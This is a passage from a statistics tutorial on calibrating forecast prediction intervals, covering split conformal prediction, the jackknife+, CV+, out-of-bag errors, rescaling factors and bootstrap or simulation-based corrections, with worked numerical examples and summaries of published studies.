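The normal interval is 12 percent wider than the calibrated one at the 80 percent level, but at 95 percent the calibrated interval is 41 percent wider. Heavy tails produced the same pattern in the last section. The single error of 7.5 contributes 40 percent of the sum of squares, so it widens the normal interval at every level. It affects the calibrated interval only at 95 percent, where the half-width equals that error. If the error had been 15, the normal half-width at 80 percent would have risen to 5.16 and the calibrated one would still be 3.1. At 95 percent, the calibrated half-width would have doubled to 15 and the normal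 one would have risen to 7.90.

These 19 errors can't show which 80 percent interval is better. Both intervals contain the same 16 errors, because no error lies between 3.1 and 3.48. The normal formula uses the size of every error, which is an advantage if the errors are normally distributed, while the calibrated width depends on where one error falls.

With 19 held-out errors, a 99 percent interval needs the 20th smallest error, which does not exist, so the only safe half-width is infinite. A finite interval requires at least 4 errors for 80 percent coverage, 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent. The normal formula gives a finite width at any level, but beyond the largest observed error that width depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

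### Why the rule gives at least 80 percent

The proof requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, for example.

The 19 calibration cases and the new case, whose outcome is still unknown, make 20 cases. The forecaster used none of them to fit the model, so the new case relates to the model in the same way as the other 19. By exchangeability, when the 20 absolute errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the new error is equally likely to be in any position, so each position has a probability of 5 percent. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than the 16th smallest calibration error, which happens when the new error is in one of the first 16 positions. The probability of this is 16 × 5, or 80 percent.

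The rule uses n + 1 rather than n because the new error also takes a place in the ranking. With 10 calibration errors and an 80 percent target, using the 8th smallest error would give a coverage of 8/11, or 73 percent. The rule gives 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, for a coverage of 9/11, or 82 percent. Lei and colleagues prove that rounding up adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the coverage if no two errors are equal. Ties can only raise the coverage further.

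The proof does not depend on the model or on the shape of the errors. A bad model has large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals are wide, but they still have the right average coverage. The proof fails for residuals from the fitting data because the model was fitted to those cases but not to the new one. The new error is therefore more likely to rank near the top.

In one simulation, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear regression to a curved relationship with errors so heavy-tailed that their variance was infinite. Each sample had 100 observations and 10 predictors, and the target coverage was 90 percent. Split conformal intervals covered 89.8 percent of new outcomes, with an average width of 7.4. Intervals from the usual regression formula covered 93.3 percent, with an average width of 8.7.

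When the linear model was correct and the errors were normal, split conformal prediction and the formula both covered about 90 percent, but the split conformal intervals were 10 percent wider. This was mainly because split conformal prediction had only 50 observations for estimating the regression.

The guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets and new cases, so coverage with any one small calibration set can be well above or below 80 percent. Errors from a time series are usually not exchangeable, so the rule is only approximate for Williams and Goodman's procedure.

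### Errors with their signs

Using absolute errors makes the interval symmetric around the forecast, which makes it wider than necessary if the forecasts are biased. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the forecasts are too high by one standard deviation on average. An 80 percent interval then needs a half-width of 1.85 standard deviations, and nearly all the outcomes it misses fall below its lower end.

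The alternative is to keep the signs of the errors and choose each end of the interval separately. With 19 errors, measured as outcome minus forecast, the 2nd smallest sets the lower end and the 18th smallest sets the upper end. By the ranking argument, the new error has a 10 percent chance of falling below the interval and the same chance of falling above it. In the biased example with many errors, the interval would run from 2.28 standard deviations below the forecast to 0.28 above it. Its half-width is 1.28 standard deviations, the same as for an unbiased forecast. Lee and Scholtes consider this automatic recentering one of the main benefits of held-out errors, because residuals from the same model often average close to zero and would not reveal the bias.

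When errors are skewed but unbiased, using signed errors makes misses equally common on both sides but may widen the interval. For the exponential errors from the last section, a calibrated symmetric interval runs from −0.94 to 0.94, with 5.7 percent of outcomes below it and 14.3 percent above. The signed interval, which is the balanced one from that section, runs from −0.89 to 1.30 and is 16 percent wider. A shop that loses more from running out of coats than from having a few left would probably prefer the signed interval.

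Signed errors also need more data, since each end of the interval depends on only one tail. A finite 80 percent interval requires at least 9 signed errors, compared with 4 absolute errors. With few errors and no clear sign of bias or skewness, absolute errors are the better choice.

### Cross-validation and the jackknife+

Split conformal prediction uses each observation either to fit the model or to set the width, which is a drawback when data are scarce. Lei and colleagues had to leave the method out of another simulation, with 500 observations and 490 predictors, because half the data was too little to fit the regression.

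Cross-validation uses every observation both to fit models and to measure forecast errors. In ten-fold cross-validation, the forecaster divides the data into ten groups, fits ten models that each leave out one group, and records each model's errors on the group it left out. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each group is a single observation. The jackknife interval is centered on the forecast from the model fitted to all the data, and its half-width is a quantile of the absolute leave-one-out errors.

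For linear regression, leave-one-out errors can be computed without refitting the model. Each equals the residual divided by one minus the observation's leverage, which measures how strongly an observation affects its own fitted value. The average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations, so with 5 coefficients and 20 observations, a typical leave-one-out error is a third larger than the residual.

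The jackknife usually works, but it has no general coverage guarantee. Its errors come from models fitted to n − 1 observations, which can behave differently from the model fitted to all n that makes the forecast. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an artificial example in which the larger sample always produces the worse model and coverage is zero. It also gives a less contrived example, least-squares regression with 100 observations and about 100 predictors. Removing a single observation could change the forecasts drastically, and 90 percent jackknife intervals covered only about half of new outcomes. Intervals based on residuals had zero width and zero coverage, because the regression fitted its training data perfectly.

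Their jackknife+ method takes this instability into account. For each observation i, the forecaster

- fits a model to all the other observations;
- records its absolute error on observation i;
- uses the same model to forecast the new case, and adds and subtracts that error.

With 19 observations, this gives 19 lower ends and 19 upper ends. The 80 percent interval runs from the 4th smallest lower end to the 16th smallest upper end. It is almost the same as the jackknife interval when the 19 models make similar predictions for the new case, and usually wider when their predictions differ. In the simulation with 100 predictors, the jackknife+ kept its coverage at about 90 percent with intervals only slightly wider than the jackknife's.

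Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α, where α is the allowed share of misses, but the jackknife+ guarantees only 1 − 2α, which is 60 percent for a nominal 80 percent interval.

The doubling comes from comparing errors of different models. For each pair among the 20 cases (the 19 observations and the new one), we fit a model to the other 18 and compare the pair's errors. The new outcome can fall outside the jackknife+ interval only if the new case has the larger error in at least 16 of its 19 comparisons. If a single model supplied all the errors, they would have one consistent order, and only the cases with the four largest errors could reach 16. But each pair has its own model, so A's error can exceed B's, B's can exceed C's, and C's can exceed A's, which allows more than four cases to reach 16.

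We can still bound the number of cases that pass. Suppose s cases pass. Each has the smaller error in at most 3 of its comparisons, so together they have the smaller error at most 3s times. They have s(s − 1)/2 comparisons with one another, and in each comparison one of them has the smaller error. Therefore s(s − 1)/2 is at most 3s, so s is at most 7. By exchangeability, the new case is among them with probability at most 7/20, so coverage is at least 65 percent for 19 observations. The general bound of 60 percent follows in the same way.

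Barber and colleagues show that no better general guarantee is possible for the jackknife+, but their examples in which coverage falls nearly to the guaranteed level are artificial. On real data about crime rates, blog comments and medical visits, they trained three kinds of model on 200 cases each. The jackknife+ intervals contained very close to the intended 90 percent of outcomes. Split conformal intervals also had about the right coverage but were sometimes much wider.

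Fitting one model per observation is slow for large datasets. CV+ instead applies the same construction to the ten models of ten-fold cross-validation. In tidymodels' *Conformal inference for regression models*, a software tutorial, a neural network trained on 1,000 simulated cases gave 90 percent CV+ intervals with a width of 0.65 and a coverage of 89.4 percent. Split conformal intervals calibrated on 250 additional cases had a width of 0.73 and a coverage of 93.0 percent. The noise in the simulation was normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the ideal width was 0.66. CV+ came closer to the ideal width and to 90 percent coverage, but chance variation in the 250 calibration cases could explain the difference.

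### Out-of-bag errors

A random forest provides held-out errors without any further fitting. It averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each fitted to a sample of n cases drawn with replacement from the n training cases. Each sample leaves out a given case with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37 percent, so in a forest of 2,000 trees, about 740 have never used that case. The average of those trees' forecasts for the case is called the out-of-bag forecast, and the outcome minus this forecast is a held-out error.

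Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Random Forest Prediction Intervals*, set the width from these errors and compared the results with two other methods on 60 real datasets from biology, engineering, business and other fields. The datasets had between 96 and 45,730 observations. The other methods were split conformal prediction and the quantile regression forest, which estimates a separate distribution for each new case from similar training cases, so its intervals vary in width. The nominal coverage was 90 percent, and the researchers measured the actual coverage by repeatedly holding out a fifth of each dataset.

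Out-of-bag and split conformal intervals both had average coverage close to 90 percent. The out-of-bag intervals were narrower on almost all 60 datasets, which makes sense because their forest was trained on all the training data instead of half. Quantile regression forests had coverage far from 90 percent on many datasets. Their intervals were narrower than the out-of-bag intervals in only a few cases, where their coverage was well below 90 percent.

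The comparison measured average coverage, which favors methods that use one width for every case. In simulations where the noise varied, Zhang and colleagues found that quantile regression forests usually did better at specific predictor values. Out-of-bag and split conformal intervals both contained the outcome far less than 90 percent of the time at one point where the noise variance was more than twice its average and the forest's forecasts were too low.

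### How much each guarantee is worth

The table gives the guaranteed average coverage of a nominal 80 percent interval. It includes two more methods with a full 80 percent guarantee. The jackknife-minmax interval runs from the lowest leave-one-out forecast minus the calibrated half-width to the highest plus the half-width. Full conformal prediction adds the new case to the data with each candidate outcome in turn, refits the model, and keeps the outcome if the new case's residual is not unusually large.

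| Method | Models to fit | Guaranteed coverage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | 1 | None | |
| Split conformal | 1 | 80% | Exchangeable cases |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | None | |
| Jackknife+ | n | 60% | Exchangeable cases |
| CV+ with ten folds | 10 | 60%, less at most √(2/n) | Exchangeable cases |
| Jackknife-minmax | n | 80% | Exchangeable cases |
| Full conformal | One per candidate value and new case | 80% | Exchangeable cases |
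| Out-of-bag | 1 forest | 80% in the limit | Independent cases, the same error distribution everywhere, a forest that converges to the true mean |
| Williams and Goodman, fixed window | One per starting point | 80% in the limit | Stationary, ergodic series |

Methods that need exchangeable cases also need a fitting procedure whose result does not depend on the order of the data, except for split conformal prediction, which works with any fitting procedure.

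The guarantees are a poor guide to which method gives the best intervals. Barber and colleagues recommend the jackknife+, even though it guarantees only 60 percent coverage for an 80 percent interval, because its actual coverage is usually close to nominal. They find jackknife-minmax intervals generally too wide and full conformal prediction too slow for most models. A forecaster who needs guaranteed 80 percent coverage could also use a 90 percent jackknife+ interval, since 1 − 2 × 0.1 is 0.8. With normal errors, this makes the interval about 28 percent wider, while splitting the data made it 10 percent wider in the simulation with 100 observations.

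Split conformal prediction has another advantage for someone who will use the same calibrated model many times. With most training sets, its intervals have nearly the right coverage on future cases, which is a stronger property than having the right coverage on average over all training sets. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, show that some methods that reuse their training data cannot guarantee this property without further assumptions.

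## Rescaling an existing interval until it hits its target

Split conformal prediction with absolute errors gives every case the same half-width. That wastes information if the model already gives wider intervals where its forecasts are worse. If those intervals are all too narrow by about the same proportion, a forecaster can widen them by multiplying every half-width by the same number.

### Calibrating on ratios

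To find that number from held-out forecasts, the forecaster

1. divides each absolute error by the half-width that the model gave for that forecast;
2. sorts the ratios and takes the one with rank (n + 1) × the nominal coverage, rounded up, as in the last section;
3. multiplies every future half-width by this ratio.

Suppose the coat shop's model gives an "80 percent" half-width of 4 coats in ordinary weeks and 10 coats in sale weeks. The table shows nine held-out weeks. A ratio above 1 means the outcome fell outside the model's interval.

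| Week | Half-width | Absolute error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2, ordinary | 4 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 3, sale | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 4, ordinary | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5, sale | 10 | 19 | 1.90 |
| 6, ordinary | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 7, sale | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 8, ordinary | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 9, sale | 10 | 16 | 1.60 |

The model's intervals contain only five of the nine outcomes. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the 8th smallest ratio is 1.6, so the new half-widths are 6.4 coats in ordinary weeks and 16 in sale weeks. If the shop calibrated on the absolute errors instead, every week would get a half-width of 16, the 8th smallest error. Both sets of intervals contain the same eight outcomes, but the rescaled ones are a third narrower on average.

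The ranking argument from the last section still guarantees at least 80 percent average coverage for exchangeable cases, because it works for any measure of how badly a forecast missed. The half-widths only have to be positive and come from a model built without using the calibration outcomes.

The overall width of the original intervals doesn't affect the final ones, because doubling all the original half-widths would halve the ratios and so halve the factor. The forecaster can therefore start from any number that tends to be larger when the error is larger. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest a model's estimated standard deviation, the disagreement between several models, or a second model trained to predict the size of the error.

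Each nominal level needs its own scaling factor. For example, with the heavy-tailed errors used earlier, intervals from a normal formula have to shrink at 80 percent and widen at 99 percent.

### What one factor can't repair

Rescaling preserves the model's estimate of which cases are harder, and by what proportion. The table shows what happens when that estimate is wrong, using the earlier series with two calm periods for every volatile one and standard deviations of 1 and 2.9. It lists four models, each with the factor that brings its overall coverage to 80 percent in the long run.

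| Model's half-widths, calm and volatile | Factor | Rescaled half-widths | Coverage, calm | Coverage, volatile | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 and 1.86 (right proportions) | 2.00 | 1.28 and 3.72 | 80% | 80% | 5.7 |
| 1 and 6 (exaggerated difference) | 1.07 | 1.07 and 6.40 | 71% | 97% | 6.8 |
| 1 and 1 (no difference) | 1.96 | 1.96 and 1.96 | 95% | 50% | 6.9 |
| 2 and 1 (wrong order) | 1.54 | 3.08 and 1.54 | 99.8% | 40% | 8.8 |

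The factor completely repairs the first model, whose half-widths were all half the correct size. The last model has its widths in the wrong order, and after rescaling it does much worse than a constant width. The second model has them in the right order, but it makes the difference between the two states about twice as large as it really is, which removes nearly all the benefit of adapting the width.

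A forecaster can check for this fault by grouping held-out cases by half-width and comparing coverage between the groups. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that a large spread in widths is not necessarily good, because the wide intervals may not belong to the hard cases.

The forecaster can instead add the same amount to every half-width, which keeps the differences between cases but makes them proportionally smaller. In the coat example, the forecaster subtracts each half-width from its error and adds the 8th smallest result, 6, to every half-width. The half-widths become 10 and 16, and their average falls between the averages for the rescaled and constant half-widths. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer this method when a model can estimate the two ends of the interval directly, since a standard deviation may be a poor guide to where those ends should be.

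### Do the model's widths help in practice?

*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of calibrating neural networks that give a range of possible outcomes. One was the ratio method, with the standard deviation of those outcomes as the starting half-width. The paper compared 90 percent intervals using a version of the interval score that penalizes misses more when coverage is clearly too low.

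In the first artificial series, a wave with noise that was largest at its peaks and troughs, quantile regression gave the best widths. This method learns percentiles of the outcome directly. After calibration, its adaptive intervals scored about 0.60, better than the 0.67 to 0.73 for constant widths. In the second series, new waves appeared only in the test data. The quantile regression intervals stayed too narrow, and none reached acceptable coverage. Monte Carlo dropout did better. It repeats a forecast with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary, and they varied more on the unfamiliar data.

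On six collections of real series, adaptive intervals generally scored better than constant ones. For one solar-power series, quantile regression lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.22. But for a weekly series from the M4 competition, the widths from dropout did not follow the actual errors, and the adaptive intervals had low coverage and poor scores. Schweizer and colleagues also found that the ratio method can become unstable when the spread estimate is noisy.

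*Think Before You Forecast* (2026) reports a less favorable result from tests of six pretrained forecasting models on six datasets. A small neural network estimated the spread of the errors from twelve features of each case, and calibration then rescaled it. With the same point forecasts, these intervals scored worse than constant widths in at least 31 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a few percent. The exceptions were all on Beijing air pollution data. The constant widths were a strong baseline because they were set separately for each horizon and variable, so they already captured some of the differences in difficulty. A forecaster should therefore compare learned widths with constant widths of this kind before relying on them.

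### Searching for the best score

The forecaster can also try a list of factors on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest average interval score, which combines width with a penalty for the distance of each miss. *Déjà vu* (Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of search for forecasts made without fitting a model to the series. The method finds the 500 series in the M4 data whose histories most resemble that of the target series, and adjusts their later values to the target's level and seasonal pattern. The median of these adjusted values is the point forecast, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a first 95 percent interval. This interval can be too narrow, because series chosen for their similarity vary too little.

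To widen it, Kang and colleagues hold out the last h observations of the target series and forecast them from the earlier data. They then try every value of δ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, in the formulas

lower end = (1 − δ) × lower percentile

upper end = (1 + δ) × upper percentile

and use the value with the lowest scaled interval score for the real forecast.

These formulas multiply the ends of the interval instead of its half-width. If the original interval has midpoint m and half-width a, the new half-width is a + δm, so the amount added depends on the level of the series. With δ = 0.1, an interval from 90 to 110 becomes 81 to 121, and its half-width doubles from 10 to 20. An interval from 990 to 1,010 becomes 891 to 1,111, and its half-width rises from 10 to 110. Choosing δ separately for each series partly corrects this, but the steps can be too coarse. Even the smallest step, 0.01,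 doubles the half-width of the second interval. If the values are negative, the formulas make the interval narrower. Multiplying the half-width avoids these problems.

The search also uses little data, since h is 6 for yearly series, 8 for quarterly and 18 for monthly. At 95 percent, the score rises by 40 for each unit of distance between an outcome and the interval it falls outside. One miss by a unit among six yearly outcomes adds 40/6 = 6.7 to the average score, while moving both ends of all six intervals out by a unit adds only 2. The search will therefore usually widen the intervals until they contain all six outcomes, so the result depends on the worst miss in one short stretch of data.

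Kang and colleagues tested the method on 3,830 series from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions. The table gives the coverage of the nominal 95 percent intervals, followed by the scaled interval score.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 81.6%, 37.0 | 85.1%, 13.0 | 90.7%, 7.3 |
| ARIMA | 77.3%, 45.6 | 80.2%, 15.0 | 89.3%, 8.3 |
| Theta, the winner of the M3 competition | 80.9%, 39.6 | 84.5%, 13.8 | 88.8%, 8.0 |
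| Average of three smoothing methods | 77.2%, 42.4 | 84.3%, 13.4 | 89.3%, 7.9 |
| Similarity, calibrated | 88.7%, 26.4 | 86.9%, 12.8 | 90.5%, 7.6 |
| Average of similarity and exponential smoothing | 89.6%, 26.8 | 89.9%, 11.2 | 93.1%, 6.6 |

On yearly data, the calibrated similarity intervals did much better than those from exponential smoothing. They were 13 percent wider, but their score was 29 percent lower (lower is better). Most of the improvement was at the upper end, where the share of outcomes above the interval fell from 13 to 5 percent. On quarterly data the two methods had similar scores, and on monthly data exponential smoothing was slightly better.

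No method reached 95 percent coverage. Kang and colleagues give no results for similarity intervals without calibration and did not rescale the other methods' intervals, so the comparison can't show how much the calibration helped. Some of the yearly improvement may come from better forecasts.

Forecasters can use the same search to choose other settings. *State-Matched Sequence Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses it to decide how much recent history defines the current state of a series and how many similar past states to calibrate on. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) recommends it for choosing how many recent errors to keep.

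### Aiming for coverage or for the score

The factor with the lowest interval score does not always give the stated coverage. Suppose a forecaster increases the factor by a small amount ε. An interval with original half-width a becomes wider by 2aε. If the outcome lies outside it, the penalty also falls by (2/α)aε, where α is the allowed share of misses. Over all the forecasts, the two effects balance when

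(sum of the half-widths of intervals that miss) / (sum of all half-widths) = α.

All misses count equally toward coverage, but misses by wide intervals count more in choosing the factor with the best score. Both criteria give the same factor if all the half-widths are equal, or if wide and narrow intervals miss equally often.

Otherwise the two factors can differ widely. The model above with half-widths of 1 and 6 needs a factor of 1.07 for 80 percent coverage, but its best-scoring factor is 0.76, which gives only 66 percent. Its intervals for volatile periods are so wide that shrinking them improves the score more than the extra misses in calm periods worsen it. If the model had instead understated the difference between calm and volatile periods, with half-widths of 1 and 1.5, the best-scoring factor would give 83 percent coverage. A large gap between the two factors is therefore a sign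 that the model's proportions are wrong.

A forecaster who has told users that an interval covers 80 percent of outcomes can't defend 66 percent coverage with a better score. As a sensible compromise, Schweizer and colleagues suggest rejecting methods whose coverage is more than 1.645 standard errors below the nominal level, then choosing the method with the best score from the rest.

### The TEMPER study

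*TEMPER* (Vercellino, 2026) compared several ways of widening the intervals of a new neural forecasting method. The data were three simulated daily series, each forecast from eight dates at horizons of 1, 5, 20 and 60 days. Forecasts from the first six dates formed the calibration set, and those from the last two gave 24 test cases (3 series × 2 dates × 4 horizons).

The nominal coverage was 90 percent. Two methods multiplied every half-width by a fixed factor, 1.5 or 2. The other two were conformal rules, which calibrated each horizon separately on absolute errors or on ratios of error to half-width. Widths and scores are percentages of the series' level on the forecast date.

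| Method | Outcomes inside | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original intervals | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 6.25 | 29.47 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 19 of 24 | 79.2% | 9.37 | 19.50 |
| Factor of 2 | 22 of 24 | 91.7% | 12.49 | 15.07 |
| Conformal, absolute errors | 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 21.85 | 22.24 |
| Conformal, ratios | 23 of 24 | 95.8% | 17.68 | 18.41 |

Calibrating on ratios gave narrower intervals than calibrating on absolute errors and covered more outcomes, so the model's own widths seem to have been informative. Both conformal rules gave wide intervals, partly because three series and six dates supply only 18 errors at each horizon. With so few errors, the rank rule for 90 percent coverage selects the largest.

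With 24 independent cases, the standard error of a 90 percent coverage rate is 6.1 points. Coverage of the original intervals is almost six standard errors below the target, while coverage for the other four methods is within two. The limit suggested by Schweizer and colleagues would be 79.9 percent. Coverage with the factor of 1.5 is below that limit, but one more hit would have put it above.

But the cases are not independent, because forecasts for the same series from the same date share many of the same shocks, and the two test dates are only 35 days apart, so their 60-day forecasts overlap. If the 24 cases carry only as much information as six independent ones, the standard error is 12 points. Even then, the coverage of the original intervals is almost three standard errors below the target. The evidence that they are too narrow is fairly strong, at least for these simulated series.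 The ranking of the remedies is very uncertain, because one more miss by 4 percent of the level would have eliminated the factor of 2's lead over the ratio rule.

Vercellino does not present 2 as a generally optimal factor. It looks best on the same 24 cases used to compute its coverage and score, so those figures may be too favorable. Choosing the factor from the earlier dates would probably have given a smaller one. The original intervals contained 66 of 96 outcomes over all eight dates, which leaves 53 of 72, or 74 percent, for the first six. If the errors were normal, raising coverage from 74 to 90 percent would take a factor of about 1.5, which gave only 79 percent coverage on the last two dates.

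### Testing the factor on fresh data

Coverage on the calibration set can't show whether a factor works, because the forecaster chose the factor to reach that coverage. In the coat example, the rescaled intervals contain eight of the nine calibration outcomes, or 89 percent, but the ranking argument gives only an 80 percent probability that the tenth week's interval will contain its outcome. Searching over many factors or methods makes the calibration results even more misleading, because the best one's lead is usually partly luck.

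The remedy is to use separate data for fitting the model, choosing the factor and measuring the result. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026), which forecasts the size of lesions in patients' scans, calibrates on patients not used to choose the model and does not use the test patients until the final evaluation. For a time series, the test period should come after the calibration period, because real forecasts are also made after calibration. If the forecaster adjusts the factor in response to the test results, the test data have been used for calibration, and the new factor must be tested on new data.

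## Simulating calibration data

Most forecasters have only a few held-out errors for calibration, but a computer can simulate thousands of errors in seconds. Forecasters use simulation to find the distribution of the forecast error when no formula gives it, to correct the stated level of an analytic interval, and to create large collections of artificial series for choosing or training a method. Simulated errors come from a fitted model or a sample of past data, and they can be no more realistic than that source.

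### Bootstrapping the model and its errors

The bootstrap simulates collecting new data by drawing cases with replacement from the existing data, as a random forest does for each tree. Each sample gives a slightly different model, and the spread between many models shows how much the fitted model depends on chance.

Shalloway (2021), in *Simulating Prediction Intervals*, combines this spread with the size of the model's errors. To get a 90 percent interval for a new case, the forecaster

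1. draws many bootstrap samples and fits the model to each;
2. collects the errors on the cases in each sample and on the cases left out, and blends the two into one set of residuals;
3. forecasts the new case with every model;
4. subtracts the average forecast from each of these forecasts;
5. adds every residual to every difference from step 4;
6. adds the average forecast to these sums and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles.

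The second step blends the two sets of errors because those on the cases used for fitting are too small and those on the omitted cases are somewhat too large. The latter are too large because each sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct cases, so the models are fitted to less data. The blending rule, called 0.632+, gives the errors on omitted cases a weight of at least 0.632, and a higher weight if the model overfits.

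The simulation needs both the residuals and the differences between models. Shalloway warns that people often simulate only the differences, which gives a confidence interval. For the café with 100 days of sales, this mistake would give a half-width of 1.3 cups instead of 12.9. However, adding the differences to errors on omitted cases counts estimation error twice, because those errors already include it. In the earlier regression with 5 coefficients and 20 observations, the average squared error on new outcomes was 1.25σ², of which 0.25σ² was estimation error. Adding another 0.25σ² for the differences would raise the coverage of an 80 percent interval to about 84 percent. Blending in the smaller errors from the fitted cases offsets some of this increase.

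Shalloway tested the procedure on house sales in Ames, Iowa, using a linear regression for the logarithm of the price, with 2,197 sales for training and 731 for testing. With 200 bootstrap models, the procedure generated 439,400 simulated values for each test house. Its 90 percent intervals contained 92.3 percent of the test prices, compared with 92.7 percent for the usual regression formula, a difference of about three houses. The intervals' average width was about 52 percent of the predicted price, compared with 54 percent for the formula.

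The simulated widths varied much more between houses than the formula's did. They averaged 55.7 percent of the predicted price in the cheapest fifth of houses and 50.2 percent in the middle fifth, while the formula's averages differed by only 0.4 percentage points between price groups. Every house gets the same residuals, so all of this variation comes from differences between the 200 models' predictions. If the spread of those predictions for a house is half as large as the spread of the residuals, its interval is about 12 percent wider than if the predictions were identical.

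It is less clear that the wider intervals belonged to the houses with larger errors. Coverage differed significantly between price groups for the formula but not for the bootstrap. As Shalloway notes, these are two separate tests, and neither compares the methods directly. The results also come from one model and one dataset. The safest conclusion is that the bootstrap did about as well as the formula on a problem that suits the formula. Its main advantage is that it also works for models that have no formula.

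### Simulating future paths from residuals

Drawing individual observations at random would destroy the order of a time series. If the model has captured the dependence between periods, however, its residuals are roughly independent and can be drawn in any order. The residual bootstrap uses them to simulate the future:

1. Fit the model and keep its residuals.
2. Forecast the next value and add a randomly drawn residual.
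3. Treat the result as if it had happened, forecast the following value and add another residual. Continue to the longest horizon.
4. Repeat the whole path thousands of times, and at each horizon take the 10th and 90th percentiles as the ends of an 80 percent interval.

Suppose a series follows an AR(1) model with coefficient 0.8 and is now 5 units above its mean. If the first three error draws are −2, 3 and 1, the path is 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2, then 0.8 × 2 + 3 = 4.6, then 0.8 × 4.6 + 1 = 4.68 units above the mean. Another three draws give another path.

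The forecaster needs no formula for how long a shock lasts, because each simulated shock passes through the model. The shocks don't have to be normal either. For a random walk with the exponential shocks used earlier and a long history, the 80 percent interval runs from −0.89 to 1.30 one step ahead, −1.47 to 1.89 two steps ahead and −2.85 to 3.27 six steps ahead. The normal intervals are ±1.28, ±1.81 and ±3.14. At one step the correct interval is clearly lopsided, unlike the normal one. At six steps the normal interval is nearly right, because the sum of six shocks is closer to normal than a single shock.

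Simulated paths also preserve the dependence between horizons, which Wolf and Wunderli need for regions meant to contain an entire path.

The simple version still makes the intervals too narrow, because residuals are smaller than the true shocks and the simulation treats the estimated coefficients as exact. The forecaster can correct the first problem by scaling up the residuals, and the second by simulating a new past for each path and refitting the model to it. The table shows how much each change contributes in the regression with 5 coefficients and 20 observations, where the correct variance is 1.25σ². The coverage figures assume normal errors and a residual variance equal to its average value.

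| Residuals | Refit to a simulated past? | Simulated variance | Coverage of an 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | No | 0.75σ² | 68% |
| As they are | Yes | 0.94σ² | 73% |
| Scaled up by 15% | No | 1.00σ² | 75% |
| Scaled up by 15% | Yes | 1.25σ² | 80% |

*Bootstrap prediction intervals for factor models* studies forecasts based on a few factors that summarize many economic variables. Unlike the usual formula, the bootstrap does not assume normal shocks. With relatively few variables, its intervals are more accurate than the formula's even when the shocks are normal, because refitting the model reduces a bias in the estimated coefficients.

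### Correcting the nominal level

A forecaster who has a formula can keep it and change the level. If simulations show that its "80 percent" interval covers only 75 percent of outcomes, the forecaster can ask the formula for a higher level. Beran (1990), in *Calibrating prediction regions*, developed this idea into a general method. In outline, the forecaster

1. fits the model to the real data and treats the fitted model as the true process;
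2. simulates a past of the same length and the value that follows it;
3. refits the model to the simulated past and builds intervals at many nominal levels;
4. records which of these intervals contain the simulated future value;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and calculates the coverage at each level;
6. finds the level at which coverage is 80 percent, and uses it for the real forecast.

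A quicker method is to record, for each simulated case, the lowest nominal level at which the interval contains the outcome. To get 80% coverage, the forecaster then uses the 80th percentile of these levels as the nominal level. This is almost the same ranking rule as in split conformal prediction, with simulated cases as the calibration set. The forecaster can simulate 10,000 cases, which reduces the standard error of the measured coverage to 0.4 percentage points.

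The forecaster has to find Beran's correction separately for each level. *Calibrating predictive distributions* (Fonseca, Giummolè and Vidoni, 2014) extended the correction to a complete distribution for the future value, which gives limits at any level.

### Ten normal observations

Suppose a forecaster has ten independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The forecaster gives the sample mean ± 1.28s as an 80 percent interval, where s is the sample standard deviation.

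The gap between a new value and the sample mean has variance σ²(1 + 1/10). The gap divided by s√1.1 follows a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. The interval contains the new value when this ratio is within 1.28/√1.1 = 1.22 of zero, which happens with probability 74.7 percent. By simulating from the fitted normal distribution, a forecaster who doesn't know the t distribution could find this shortfall and learn that 80 percent coverage requires a nominal level of 85.3 percent. The table gives the long-run results at four levels.

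| Target | Coverage without correction | Level to ask for | Half-width before | Half-width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.4% | 53.9% | 0.67s | 0.74s |
| 80% | 74.7% | 85.3% | 1.28s | 1.45s |
| 90% | 84.9% | 94.5% | 1.64s | 1.92s |
| 95% | 90.6% | 98.2% | 1.96s | 2.37s |

The exact formula gives the same widths. At 80 percent, the multiplier from the t distribution is 1.383, and 1.383 × √1.1 is 1.45. Fisher published this interval in 1935, according to *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020). Simulation therefore only reproduces a known answer here, with a little added noise. The t distribution does not depend on the true mean or standard deviation, so simulating from slightly wrong values of them does no harm, and the answer is the same whatever the ten observations are.

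In most other models the shortfall depends on the true parameters, so a correction calculated at the estimated parameters is only approximate, though still a large improvement. In the normal example, coverage without correction is 74.7 percent with 10 observations, 77.4 with 20 and 78.7 with 40, so the error roughly halves whenever the sample doubles. Beran proved that, in well-behaved models, correction makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n, so doubling the sample divides the remaining error by about four.

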